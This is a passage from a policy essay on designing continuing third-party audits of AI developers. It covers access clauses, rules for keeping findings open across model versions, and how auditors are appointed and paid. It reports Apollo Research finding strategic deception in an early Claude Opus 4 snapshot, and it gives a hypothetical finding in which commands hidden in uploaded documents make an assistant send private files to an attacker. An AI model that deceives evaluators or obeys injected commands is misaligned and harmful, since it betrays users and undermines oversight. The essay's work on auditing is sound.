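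OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, although the private version contained more than 100. In return, METR could say whether the redactions mattered. Its report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but they learn more from it than from redactions alone.

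METR took no payment and says OpenAI was very forthcoming. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. An auditor with a contractual right to the data would have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite outsiders again.

### A minimum access clause

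Brundage and colleagues ask companies to give auditors prompt answers and rapid access to updated material after significant changes. A contract needs to set specific deadlines for both. There is no established standard for how long to keep snapshots or how quickly to answer, so the periods below are proposals based on the eight-week product described earlier.

The auditor may want to compare a version with the one tested a year earlier. If the next yearly review starts 12 months after a test and takes ten weeks, the company has to keep the old snapshot for more than 14 months. Keeping it for 18 months leaves almost four months for the company's reply and any arbitration. With seven releases a year, the company would hold ten or eleven snapshots at a time.

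The company has to answer the auditor's questions while the answers can still affect the work. If it takes five days to answer a question during a five-day release test, the auditor will have already published the statement. At OpenAI, the investigators received the fuller data on their third visit, which began 17 days after the start of the first. For a version that lasts eight weeks, 17 days would be about 30% of its life.

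A minimum clause for a continuing audit of a developer could contain these terms:

1. The company records which weights, filters, standing instructions and serving software produced each response, and lets the auditor look up any response in that record.
2. The company gives ten working days' notice of new weights, weaker or removed filters, and new tools. It can make an urgent safety repair first, but must report it within one working day.
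3. The company keeps a complete snapshot of every version the auditor has tested for 18 months after the test, and longer if a finding about that version is still open. The auditor can start running tests on it within two working days of asking, even if the company has withdrawn it from its own staff.
4. The company keeps dated histories of its filters and configuration for the same period.
5. The auditor draws a random sample of conversations every month. The company removes personal details first or lets the auditor read the conversations on its premises.
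6. The company sends incident reports within two working days of writing them, and internal test results and release decisions within five.
7. The auditor receives the same kinds of model access as the company's own evaluators, and enough queries and computing power to use them. If the company offers an alternative, it must show that the alternative works as well.
8. The company answers questions within one working day during a release test or after an alarm, and within five at other times. It has ten working days to extract data that it does not already hold in usable form.
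9. The auditor can ask for more data after seeing the first batch, and can publish a list of what it requested, what it received and when, and whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

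## Writing findings that a new model version does not cancel

A company can respond to an unfavorable finding by saying that the auditor tested an old version. This is often true, but it resolves the finding only if the company has also fixed the fault, and outsiders rarely get enough evidence to tell whether it has.

### Amazon and the "outdated version"

In August 2018, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto tested five companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. The researchers published their results in late January 2019.

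Amazon replied a day later. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud division, wrote that the researchers had used an outdated version and that Amazon had made significant improvements in November. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated which confidence threshold they used. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon advised police to ignore matches scored below 99%.

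The US think tank ITIF took the point about versions further in *Note to Press* (2019). It accused journalists of confusing the past with the present, since the tests dated from August and Amazon had updated the software before the results became public.

The dates were right, but AWS gave no error rates for its own test, which used different photos. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using older versions and asked how many had moved to the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She added that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it didn't set a threshold.

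Later evidence suggests that Amazon was at least partly right about the fault the researchers had measured. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Rekognition again in October 2019, using photos of 80 celebrities. In gender classification, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was now only 0.5 percentage points. This doesn't show that the November update fixed the problem, because the celebrity photos may have been easier and the test came almost a year after the update.

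The same researchers tested Rekognition's estimates of age, which nobody had publicly audited. Even when they accepted any answer within eight years, accuracy was 29.1 points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's results were similar, with a gap of 0.25 points for gender and 29.5 for age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested.

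### What the other companies did

An earlier version of the gender audit had covered Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers sent them the results on 19 December 2017, seven weeks before publishing them. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and the other two took about 190. When the findings came out, Buolamwini also presented IBM's own updated results. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quotes IBM calling its contact with her "a very fruitful relationship".

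The researchers then repeated the original test on the new versions. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The researchers had not given the companies the test photos, but the published study contained enough information to rebuild the set, so a company could have tuned its software to those photos. In written testimony to the US Congress (*Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*), Buolamwini (2019) noted that the improved systems still did worst on women of colour.

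Unlike Amazon's repairs, these three companies' repairs were checked by the original auditors, who repeated their original test. A company's own figures cannot replace such a repeat. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the auditors measured 17%. They traced the gap mainly to IBM's counting only answers given with at least 99% confidence.

### Claude Opus 4 and the early snapshot

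Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice in the system card, the test report that accompanies a model.

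Anthropic said the early snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful standing instructions, partly because the company had mistakenly left out the only training dataset with examples of them. It corrected this through several changes to the training. In one Anthropic test, where the standing instructions told the model to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

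This is evidence of a repair, but it doesn't cover everything Apollo found. Anthropic thought obedience to bad instructions explained Apollo's results "largely but not entirely". It also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but believed, based on similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, found it strange that the company had not brought Apollo back to test the final version, but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them. Both points seem fair, since Anthropic told readers exactly which evidence was missing, and repeating Apollo's tests would have supplied it.

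### Newer disputes, and how often the reply is right

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 had given harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. The older GPT-4o had done so for 52. Futurism quotes OpenAI's response that the study did not reflect improvements made in early October. (A difference of 11 answers in 120 could be chance, but a harmful answer to more than half the prompts is a serious result without any comparison.)

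On 27 October OpenAI published its own figures in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares ChatGPT's default model as of 15 August with the version launched on 3 October. The share of acceptable answers rose from 80.5% to 89% on difficult prompts asking for self-harm instructions, and from 27% to 93% on a new test about delusions and mania. OpenAI had built the new test around cases its existing models handled badly, which by itself makes a newer model look better, though probably not by 66 points. Other researchers' results on SpiralBench, which reversed between August and October, also suggest a real improvement. But nobody had shown that the new model did better on the campaign group's 120 prompts.

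In a March 2026 test of ten chatbots, researchers posed as users planning violence, and ChatGPT, for example, gave campus maps to one who asked about school violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the study. The new models might have been safer, but their release alone is no reason to think so.

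Companies that argue a new model version cancels a finding will often be right, but not often enough for anyone to assume it. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 newer models and estimated how much of each effect remained by September 2026.

| Result | Findings out of 50 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the effect or less remains) | 22 | Inventing citations; miscounting letters |
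| Weakened | 17 | Susceptibility to jailbreaks; some social biases |
| Persisted | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models favouring their own work when they act as judges |

Cancelling all 50 findings because newer models existed would have been wrong for at least 28 of them, and treating all 50 as still true at full strength would have been wrong for 39. The experiments came from academic papers, not audits. The estimates describe a trend across eight developers, so an "expired" fault can still be severe in a particular model, and an auditor has to test that model to find out.

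### The rule for open findings

A favourable conclusion should lapse when the system changes materially, but an adverse finding should stay open until the current version passes the auditor's original test.

The argument for this rule is based on incentives, and nobody has yet compared the rule with another in practice. If only a retest can close a finding, a company can't close it by releasing a new version, and a company that has fixed the fault has good reason to request a retest quickly. A wrongly closed finding is also harder to correct than a wrongly open one. The company can get a wrongly open finding corrected by giving the auditor access, but a user who relies on a wrongly closed one usually has no way to discover the mistake.

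"Open" must not suggest that the current version has failed if nobody has tested it. Five statuses are enough to keep this clear:

| Status | What is known about the current version |
|---|---|
| Open, failed | It failed the auditor's test |
| Open, untested | An earlier version failed, and the company has given no evidence of a repair |
| Repair reported | The company has described a repair and given evidence, but the auditor has not finished a retest |
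| Closed | It passed the auditor's test |
| Withdrawn | The company has removed the product and offers no successor |

The rule gives mostly sensible results in the cases above. Amazon's finding would have moved to "repair reported" in January 2019, and Apollo's would have moved when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's would have moved once OpenAI published its scores. The findings on violence would have been "open, untested" for Google's and OpenAI's new models, and also for Meta's unless Meta showed what it had fixed.

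It is harder to tell whether the problems found in the gender audit were fixed, because the researchers had set no pass mark. Microsoft's gap of 1.5 points looks like a repair and IBM's 16.7 doesn't, but Megvii's 3.6 could count as either. An auditor who wants to close a finding has to state in advance what result would close it.

### Objections to the rule

A slow auditor could use an open finding to pressure a company. Suppose a developer repairs a fault in a week, but the auditor has no staff free for three months. The developer's customers would see the finding listed as open for longer than the version's eight-week life, and the auditor could charge extra to come back sooner.

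A deadline in the contract can prevent this. The auditor might have ten working days to finish the retest after the company hands over the repaired version, a description of the change and its evidence. During that time the public status is "repair reported". If the auditor misses the deadline, the entry lists the auditor as the cause of the delay, and the company can take the preserved test to another approved auditor. The countdown pauses while the auditor is waiting for access or answers from the company.

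A missed deadline shouldn't close the finding automatically, because the deadline would then act as an expiry date. A company could benefit from an auditor's delay or deliberately cause one.

Companies could also abuse retests by requesting them until a system passes by luck. If a faulty system has a 4% chance of passing, ten attempts give it about a one in three chance of passing at least once. Each new request should therefore describe a new change to the system, and the record should list failed retests as well as the successful one.

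The original test may also stop working. Anthropic found that the training data for Claude Opus 4 contained about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behaviour. Early snapshots had picked up fictional details from them, and the company concluded that it could no longer rely on related tests. "The original test" should therefore mean the same method, difficulty and pass mark with new questions. The archived snapshot should still fail this new version.

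Sometimes the company objects to the test itself. Amazon's objection to the confidence threshold would have applied to any version of Rekognition. A retest cannot settle such a dispute, but the auditor can test at both the default and recommended settings and report both results. Both results would have been useful in Amazon's case because at least one police customer did not use the recommended setting.

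### What the finding record contains

An auditor can apply the rule only if the original finding was precise enough to test again. The table shows how an auditor might record a hypothetical finding about a chat assistant that can read a user's files. In this example, an attacker hides a command in a document. When the user uploads it, the assistant follows the command and sends private files to the attacker.

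| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 5, snapshot of 1 March; default instructions; safety filter and file access both on |
| Criterion | The assistant obeys hidden commands in at most 1% of test documents |
| Result | 90 of 1,500 documents (6%) |
| Preserved evidence | All documents and replies, with times; grading instructions; the complete snapshot |
| Where the fault lies | Model family: version 4 also failed, on 15 of 300 documents. Company procedure: no test for hidden commands before release |
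| Retest for the model | At most 8 failures in 1,500 new documents, on the current version with the same settings |
| Retest for the procedure | Records of the next release show that the company tested for hidden commands and acted on the results |
| Company's reply | Printed in full, with the date and any evidence |
| Status | One entry for each version still in use |

The auditor set the limit of 8 failures to allow for chance. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass this retest less than 4% of the time. One that fails 0.3% of the time would pass about 96% of the time, so a company that has made a thorough repair is unlikely to fail by chance.

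The entry on where the fault lies shows how much a new version could have fixed. If the fault is limited to one version, as with a broken update, testing the next version is enough. A fault shared by a model family, such as the bias that Facchini found in successive models, is likely to return, so the auditor should repeat the test at every release. The auditor can tell the two apart by running the test on an older snapshot or a sister model.

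Only a change in a company's procedure can close a finding about that procedure. In the face-analysis audits, a finding limited to gender classification would have closed once Amazon and Microsoft improved that feature, even though the age gap remained. A finding that neither company had shown it tested all its features on darker-skinned women would have stayed open. Claude Opus 4 would also have needed two findings, one about the model's deceptive behaviour and one about how a training dataset went missing without anyone noticing.

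The auditor should give the company the exact settings and enough examples to reproduce the fault, perhaps 100 of the 1,500 documents, and keep the rest private. This would address Wood's complaint that Amazon could not reproduce the face-analysis results.

### How software security handles versions

Security researchers solved part of this problem long ago. An advisory about a software flaw usually lists the affected versions and the first version that contains the fix, so a customer running version 2.3 can see whether the flaw affects them. The release of version 2.4 does not resolve the finding unless the advisory lists that version as fixed.

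A newer format called VEX lets a supplier state whether a known flaw affects a product. The supplier chooses between "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation", and must give a reason for choosing "not affected". An AI company that calls a finding obsolete should also have to give a reason. The list of versions also covers customers who haven't upgraded, whom Buolamwini asked about, because an old version stays listed as "failed" for as long as anyone can use it.

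The comparison has limits. A programmer can often point to the faulty lines of code and confirm that the new version no longer contains them. Retraining a model changes billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that caused the fault, so "fixed" has to mean that the failure rate fell below an agreed limit in a test of a specified size. Suppliers also write many security advisories about their own products. In an audit, the company can report a repair, but the auditor should decide whether the finding's status changes.

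### Duties to respond and to correct

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to respond to their auditors. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. If the result is anything other than "positive", the company has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but must justify the decision and describe any alternative measures. It must publish this report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit.

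Platforms published the first implementation reports in late November 2024. They have used these reports both to promise changes and to dispute their auditors' conclusions, as the law allows. This gives readers both sides and prevents a company from ignoring a finding. However, a platform can meet the duty with a plan, and the Act requires no independent retest before the next yearly audit. An implementation report that contained evidence would therefore justify the status "repair reported" at most. A month is also more than half the life of an eight-week version, so an AI audit needs a shorter deadline for the company's reply. Ten working days would match the auditor's deadline for the retest.

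The reverse problem arises when an auditor learns that a published report was wrong. Under US and international financial auditing standards, an auditor generally has no duty to revise a report because of an event that occurs after it. But if the auditor discovers a fact that already existed at the date of the report and would have changed it, the auditor must raise the matter with the company and establish whether the accounts need correcting. If the company will not warn the people relying on the accounts, the auditor must try to stop that reliance, for instance by notifying regulators.

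AI auditors can use the same distinction. Suppose an auditor approved an assistant in March and learns in June that the company ran the test with a stricter filter than customers had. The filters already differed in March, so the auditor should correct the report and tell everyone who received it. If the company instead weakened the filter in May, the March report was accurate and the approval lapsed in May.

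A new jailbreak is harder to classify. If someone discovers it in June and it also works on the March snapshot, the weakness existed when the auditor approved the assistant. The auditor should add the result to the March report. Missing it doesn't mean the auditor was careless, because no test covers every possible attack.

### When the company refuses a retest

A company might avoid a bad result by refusing access to the new version. Courts can respond to similar conduct with an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have harmed its case. US federal courts can apply this to lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

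When financial auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one. They give an adverse opinion only when they have evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

The cautious approach is usually enough for an AI finding, because an open finding already puts the burden on the company. If the company refuses a retest, the finding stays "open, untested" and the auditor records the date of the refusal. The auditor should not write that the new version failed. A hospital choosing a chatbot can still treat a refusal as a failure, and can state this in its purchasing rules in advance.

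An adverse inference is appropriate when the company destroys evidence it had agreed to keep. If the contract requires a snapshot and the company deletes it after receiving an unfavorable draft report, the auditor could reasonably decide every disputed point that depended on the snapshot against the company. This does not apply to a company that never had the evidence. A buyer, for example, cannot preserve a model that its provider has withdrawn, and the record should give that as the reason the evidence is missing.

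### A release between the test and the report

The invented finding about hidden commands shows how the rule works when a new version arrives before publication. The developer releases version 5 on day 1, and the auditor begins six weeks of investigation, to be followed by four weeks of writing the report. On day 30 the auditor confirms that the assistant obeys hidden commands in 6% of documents. Users are at risk, so the auditor tells the developer that day instead of waiting for the draft.

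The company releases version 6 on day 57. It asks the auditor to remove the finding because customers can no longer use version 5, but it supplies no test results. The auditor changes the status to "open, untested" and asks for access to version 6.

Over the next week, the auditor tests both versions on 1,500 new documents. The version 5 snapshot fails on 87 of them (5.8%), so the new documents are about as hard as the old ones. Version 6 fails on 33 (2.2%), which is less than half the version 5 rate but still well over the 1% limit.

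The report, published on day 70, gives both results, prints the company's request to remove the finding, and lists version 6 as "open, failed". If findings lapsed when a new version replaced the old one, the report would have contained no warning, and users of version 6 would have kept uploading documents to an assistant whose failure rate is more than twice the agreed limit.

On day 78 the company adds a filter that scans uploaded documents for commands. It describes the change and supplies its own test results, and the status becomes "repair reported". The auditor has ten working days to retest and takes five. Version 6 with the filter fails on 4 of another 1,500 documents, so the auditor closes the finding about the model on day 85. The finding about the company's procedure stays open because the company has not yet released a version under a new procedure.

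Closing the finding is a favourable conclusion, so it has validity conditions like any other. It holds for version 6 with the new filter switched on. When the company releases version 7 on day 113, the auditor includes hidden commands in the release test and checks the company's records to see whether the company ran its own test first. If version 7 fails, the auditor reopens the old finding instead of starting a new one, so customers can see that the fault has come back.

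## Appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor

If only the auditor's retest can close an adverse finding, the auditor has power over the company. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, which creates a conflict of interest. After two years, an auditor knows which logs are unreliable, whom to ask and how the company's models tend to fail, so the company can't easily mislead or surprise it. However, a long engagement also worsens the conflict, because the auditor may come to rely on the company for much of its income and people on both sides may become friends.

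AI auditors depend on developers for access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften a finding. METR acknowledged a similar pressure after its unpaid investigation at OpenAI. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how Brundage's institute tries to stay close to the industry while remaining independent of it.

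### What happened when financial auditors stayed

In financial auditing, a new auditor often seems to be a bigger risk than a long-serving one. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting by US companies was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and found no evidence that it became more likely after a long tenure. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that the quality of reported earnings rose with tenure. Neither study proves that longer tenure improves an audit, because troubled companies may change auditors more often.

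The results look worse when the same partner leads the audit for many years. In Australia, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that partners who had led an audit for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a company might fail. US law requires the lead partner to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. EU rules generally require listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow longer.

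Since the 1970s, Italy has required companies to change audit firms after at most three terms of three years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that Italian auditors insisted on more cautious accounts in their last term, when they could no longer win reappointment. But Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm. These findings support a single long term without renewal, since a three-year term would end just as the auditor was getting better.

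Evidence on whether being paid by the client makes auditors more lenient is mixed. Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that local offices of the largest US accounting firms were no more lenient towards clients that provided more of their income, perhaps because a scandal at a big client would do them more damage. Lennox (2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choices about switching auditors, which suggests that some shopped successfully for a good opinion. The freedom to replace the auditor may therefore matter more than the fee.

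Bond ratings provide a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings, on average, than S&P did. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging issuers in 1974.

### Five ways to appoint an auditor

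The entries in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has compared the five arrangements on the same AI system.

| Arrangement | Speed | Depth | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the company | Fast to start | Whatever the contract allows | Weak, if the company can replace the firm |
| Auditor assigned or paid by a third party | Slow to set up, then similar | Depends on who can compel access | Stronger, though the auditor still needs cooperation |
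| Evaluators placed permanently inside the company | Very fast; they can see decisions before a release | Potentially very deep | At risk from familiarity |
| Government body | Slow to build | Deep, if the law gives it powers | Free of fees but exposed to politics |
| Many outside testers | Often within days of a release | Shallow | Strong |

An auditor hired by the company it audits can start now, and its reputation gives it a reason to be honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. But the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving those books. That threat may be even weaker in AI, where it can be hard to trace a fault the auditor missed back to the audit.

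The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, with 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. Some plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a set fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid the assigned auditors more for accurate readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

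The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors. A smokestack reading is also easier for a second team to repeat than an assessment of a company's safety culture.

Insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for AI audits. A levy of 0.01% on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year. Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, but an insurer that excludes AI harms from its policies has no such incentive to judge them accurately. They don't recommend a single funding model, but at AAL-3, the level for multi-year audits, they require someone other than the company to pay.

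Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues for placing evaluators inside companies permanently. A few people from an outside organisation would read internal messages, inspect logs and question executives, and could contact government directly. Companies make many risky decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test, and an evaluator who visits once a year will learn of them too late. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring suggests that even a short placement can be useful.

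The evaluators may come to see things as the company does. Leicht acknowledges this risk but thinks it is greater while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators. If the government required access, evaluators could be more adversarial. He also suggests rotating them.

A legal mandate may not be enough to keep auditors independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervisors working inside large banks, with legal powers and no dependence on fees from the banks. A 2009 review of the New York Fed's failures, which it commissioned from Columbia professor David Beim, found that these supervisors were too deferential to the banks. A mandate removes auditors' fear of losing access, but not their wish to get along with people they see every day. Someone who doesn't work on site should therefore write the final conclusions, and the on-site auditors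 should be rotated regularly.

A government body could demand documents, punish lies and see classified information about threats. It can also be large, and in early 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the UK's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Leicht objects that the US government lacks the expertise, that its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. The first two objections are about the United States in 2026, and could be overcome with money and a settled mandate. Governments also publish little about the tests they run, which makes those tests less useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

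Outside testers with ordinary accounts are the hardest for a company to capture, because there are many of them and few need its favour. They also see what customers see, so they can test defences that an auditor with special permissions can't properly test, such as monitoring for people who split a harmful task across several accounts. But outsiders can't inspect internal models or tell which filter blocked a request, and the company may suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find.

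A continuing audit can combine these arrangements. An assigned firm could lead it, place rotating staff inside the company and investigate reports from outside testers. Until there is a way to assign auditors, the company will have to hire the firm itself, and the contract will have to protect the firm's independence as much as possible.

### What a continuing audit might cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate the price of an audit at each of their assurance levels, but say the figures have "very high uncertainty".

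| Level | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 for an engagement of weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more for an engagement of several months |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year |

These figures give a rough cost estimate for the eight-week product. The traditional ten-week audit takes 160 auditor-days. If it costs as much as an AAL-1 engagement, each day costs about $1,900 to $3,750. The design with a yearly review, release tests and daily checks takes 335 days in its first year, so it would cost about $630,000 to $1.3 million. A full audit of all seven releases would cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million.

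Computing power could add a lot to the cost of an audit. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, which is within the estimated cost of a whole AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs over time, though auditors may spend the savings on more testing as the risks grow.

### Too few auditors, and too few clients

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to handle both investigations and permanent placements, but warns against making the government depend on a single group.

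Staffing is more feasible at the lower assurance levels. If an auditor can spend 200 days a year on audits, a product that needs 335 auditor-days a year takes fewer than two full-time auditors, and 30 such products would take about 50. But each release test needs four people in the same week, so if three companies release models that week, the tests need twelve. Some of these people need rare skills, such as judging whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon.

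The shortage also makes independence harder to achieve. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI companies or still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. They also propose training university researchers to audit part-time.

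The small number of AI companies to audit is also a problem. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees often counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited six AI companies for equal fees and did nothing else would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need other kinds of clients to stay below either limit, or the limit for AI audits would need to be higher.

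Some qualified firms may also refuse the riskiest work. An auditor paid $500,000 could be sued for far more if its report lowered a developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but not a blanket exemption, which could leave nobody liable for harm.

### The White House accord

The largest test of company-hired auditors is about to begin under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or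 evaluator independently assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced the ones that Stan lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
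| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold the board committee's review |

The auditors will start up to a month before the standards must be in place. An auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge the company against the auditor's own advice. The standards are also internal, so a company can set easy ones and meet them.

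The accord leaves open almost everything that would make this a continuing audit. It does not set a level of access, so a three-week test through an API might satisfy it as well as a year of visits. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but none for finishing an audit or starting the next one. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no duty to publish. The accord is voluntary, so there is no penalty for breaking it, although Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which makes it unclear whether the auditor would check a company's controls or run one of them.

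Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might even assess controls it helped design. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but her description of the gap is correct and can be checked against the two-page accord. She also praises a new joint offering from the US accountants' institute and an AI certification company that combines a SOC 2 report with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

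### Mandatory audits in Illinois and registration in California

State law will fill some of these gaps later. Illinois will require a yearly audit, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as the first in the US. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, which is a year after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

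California has focused on the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits. These assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit done only for the White House accord might fall outside the rule. OpenAI supported the laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California was setting its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

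The independence rules became weaker on one point before the law passed. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit, alongside a general rule against relationships that could impair independence. A ban that ends with the audit leaves auditors with much the same reason to be lenient, because they can still hope to join the company soon afterwards.

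### Standards for auditors, and someone to enforce them

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. METR, RAND, Brundage's institute and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, says that payment must not depend on the result, and that evaluators must be free to choose their methods and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers disclosure of who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access and publication. None of these terms deals with contract renewal, so an evaluator could follow them all and still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again.

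OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and it issued guidance on third-party evaluations in May 2026. Publishing such terms lets evaluators see when their own offer is worse. But a company can rewrite its own guidance, so the contract should include every promise the auditor relies on.

Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. The new body would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than a government agency can, but the government would approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors who do poor work or withdraw their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside AI and auditing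 to limit industry influence.

Some evidence suggests that inspections work. The PCAOB also inspects foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some countries would not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors in countries that allowed inspections gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

An inspector can have the same staffing problem as an auditor. The accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after it hired people from the PCAOB and used confidential information to learn which of its audits the board would inspect. An AI inspector would hold even more useful secrets, such as the questions in auditors' private tests, so it would need cooling-off rules for its employees.

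A body to inspect auditors would cost money and take time to create. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier, simpler version of California's register. An inspection a year later would be too late to warn customers of an eight-week product, but it could still show whether the auditor deserved to keep the job. Until an inspector exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and donors to fund independent reviews of audit quality, with public reports at least every quarter.

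### Contract terms for an auditor who stays

The contract should also contain the access clause and the deadlines for replies and retests. The numbers below are proposals, since there is no established practice for multi-year AI audits.

| Subject | Proposed term | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
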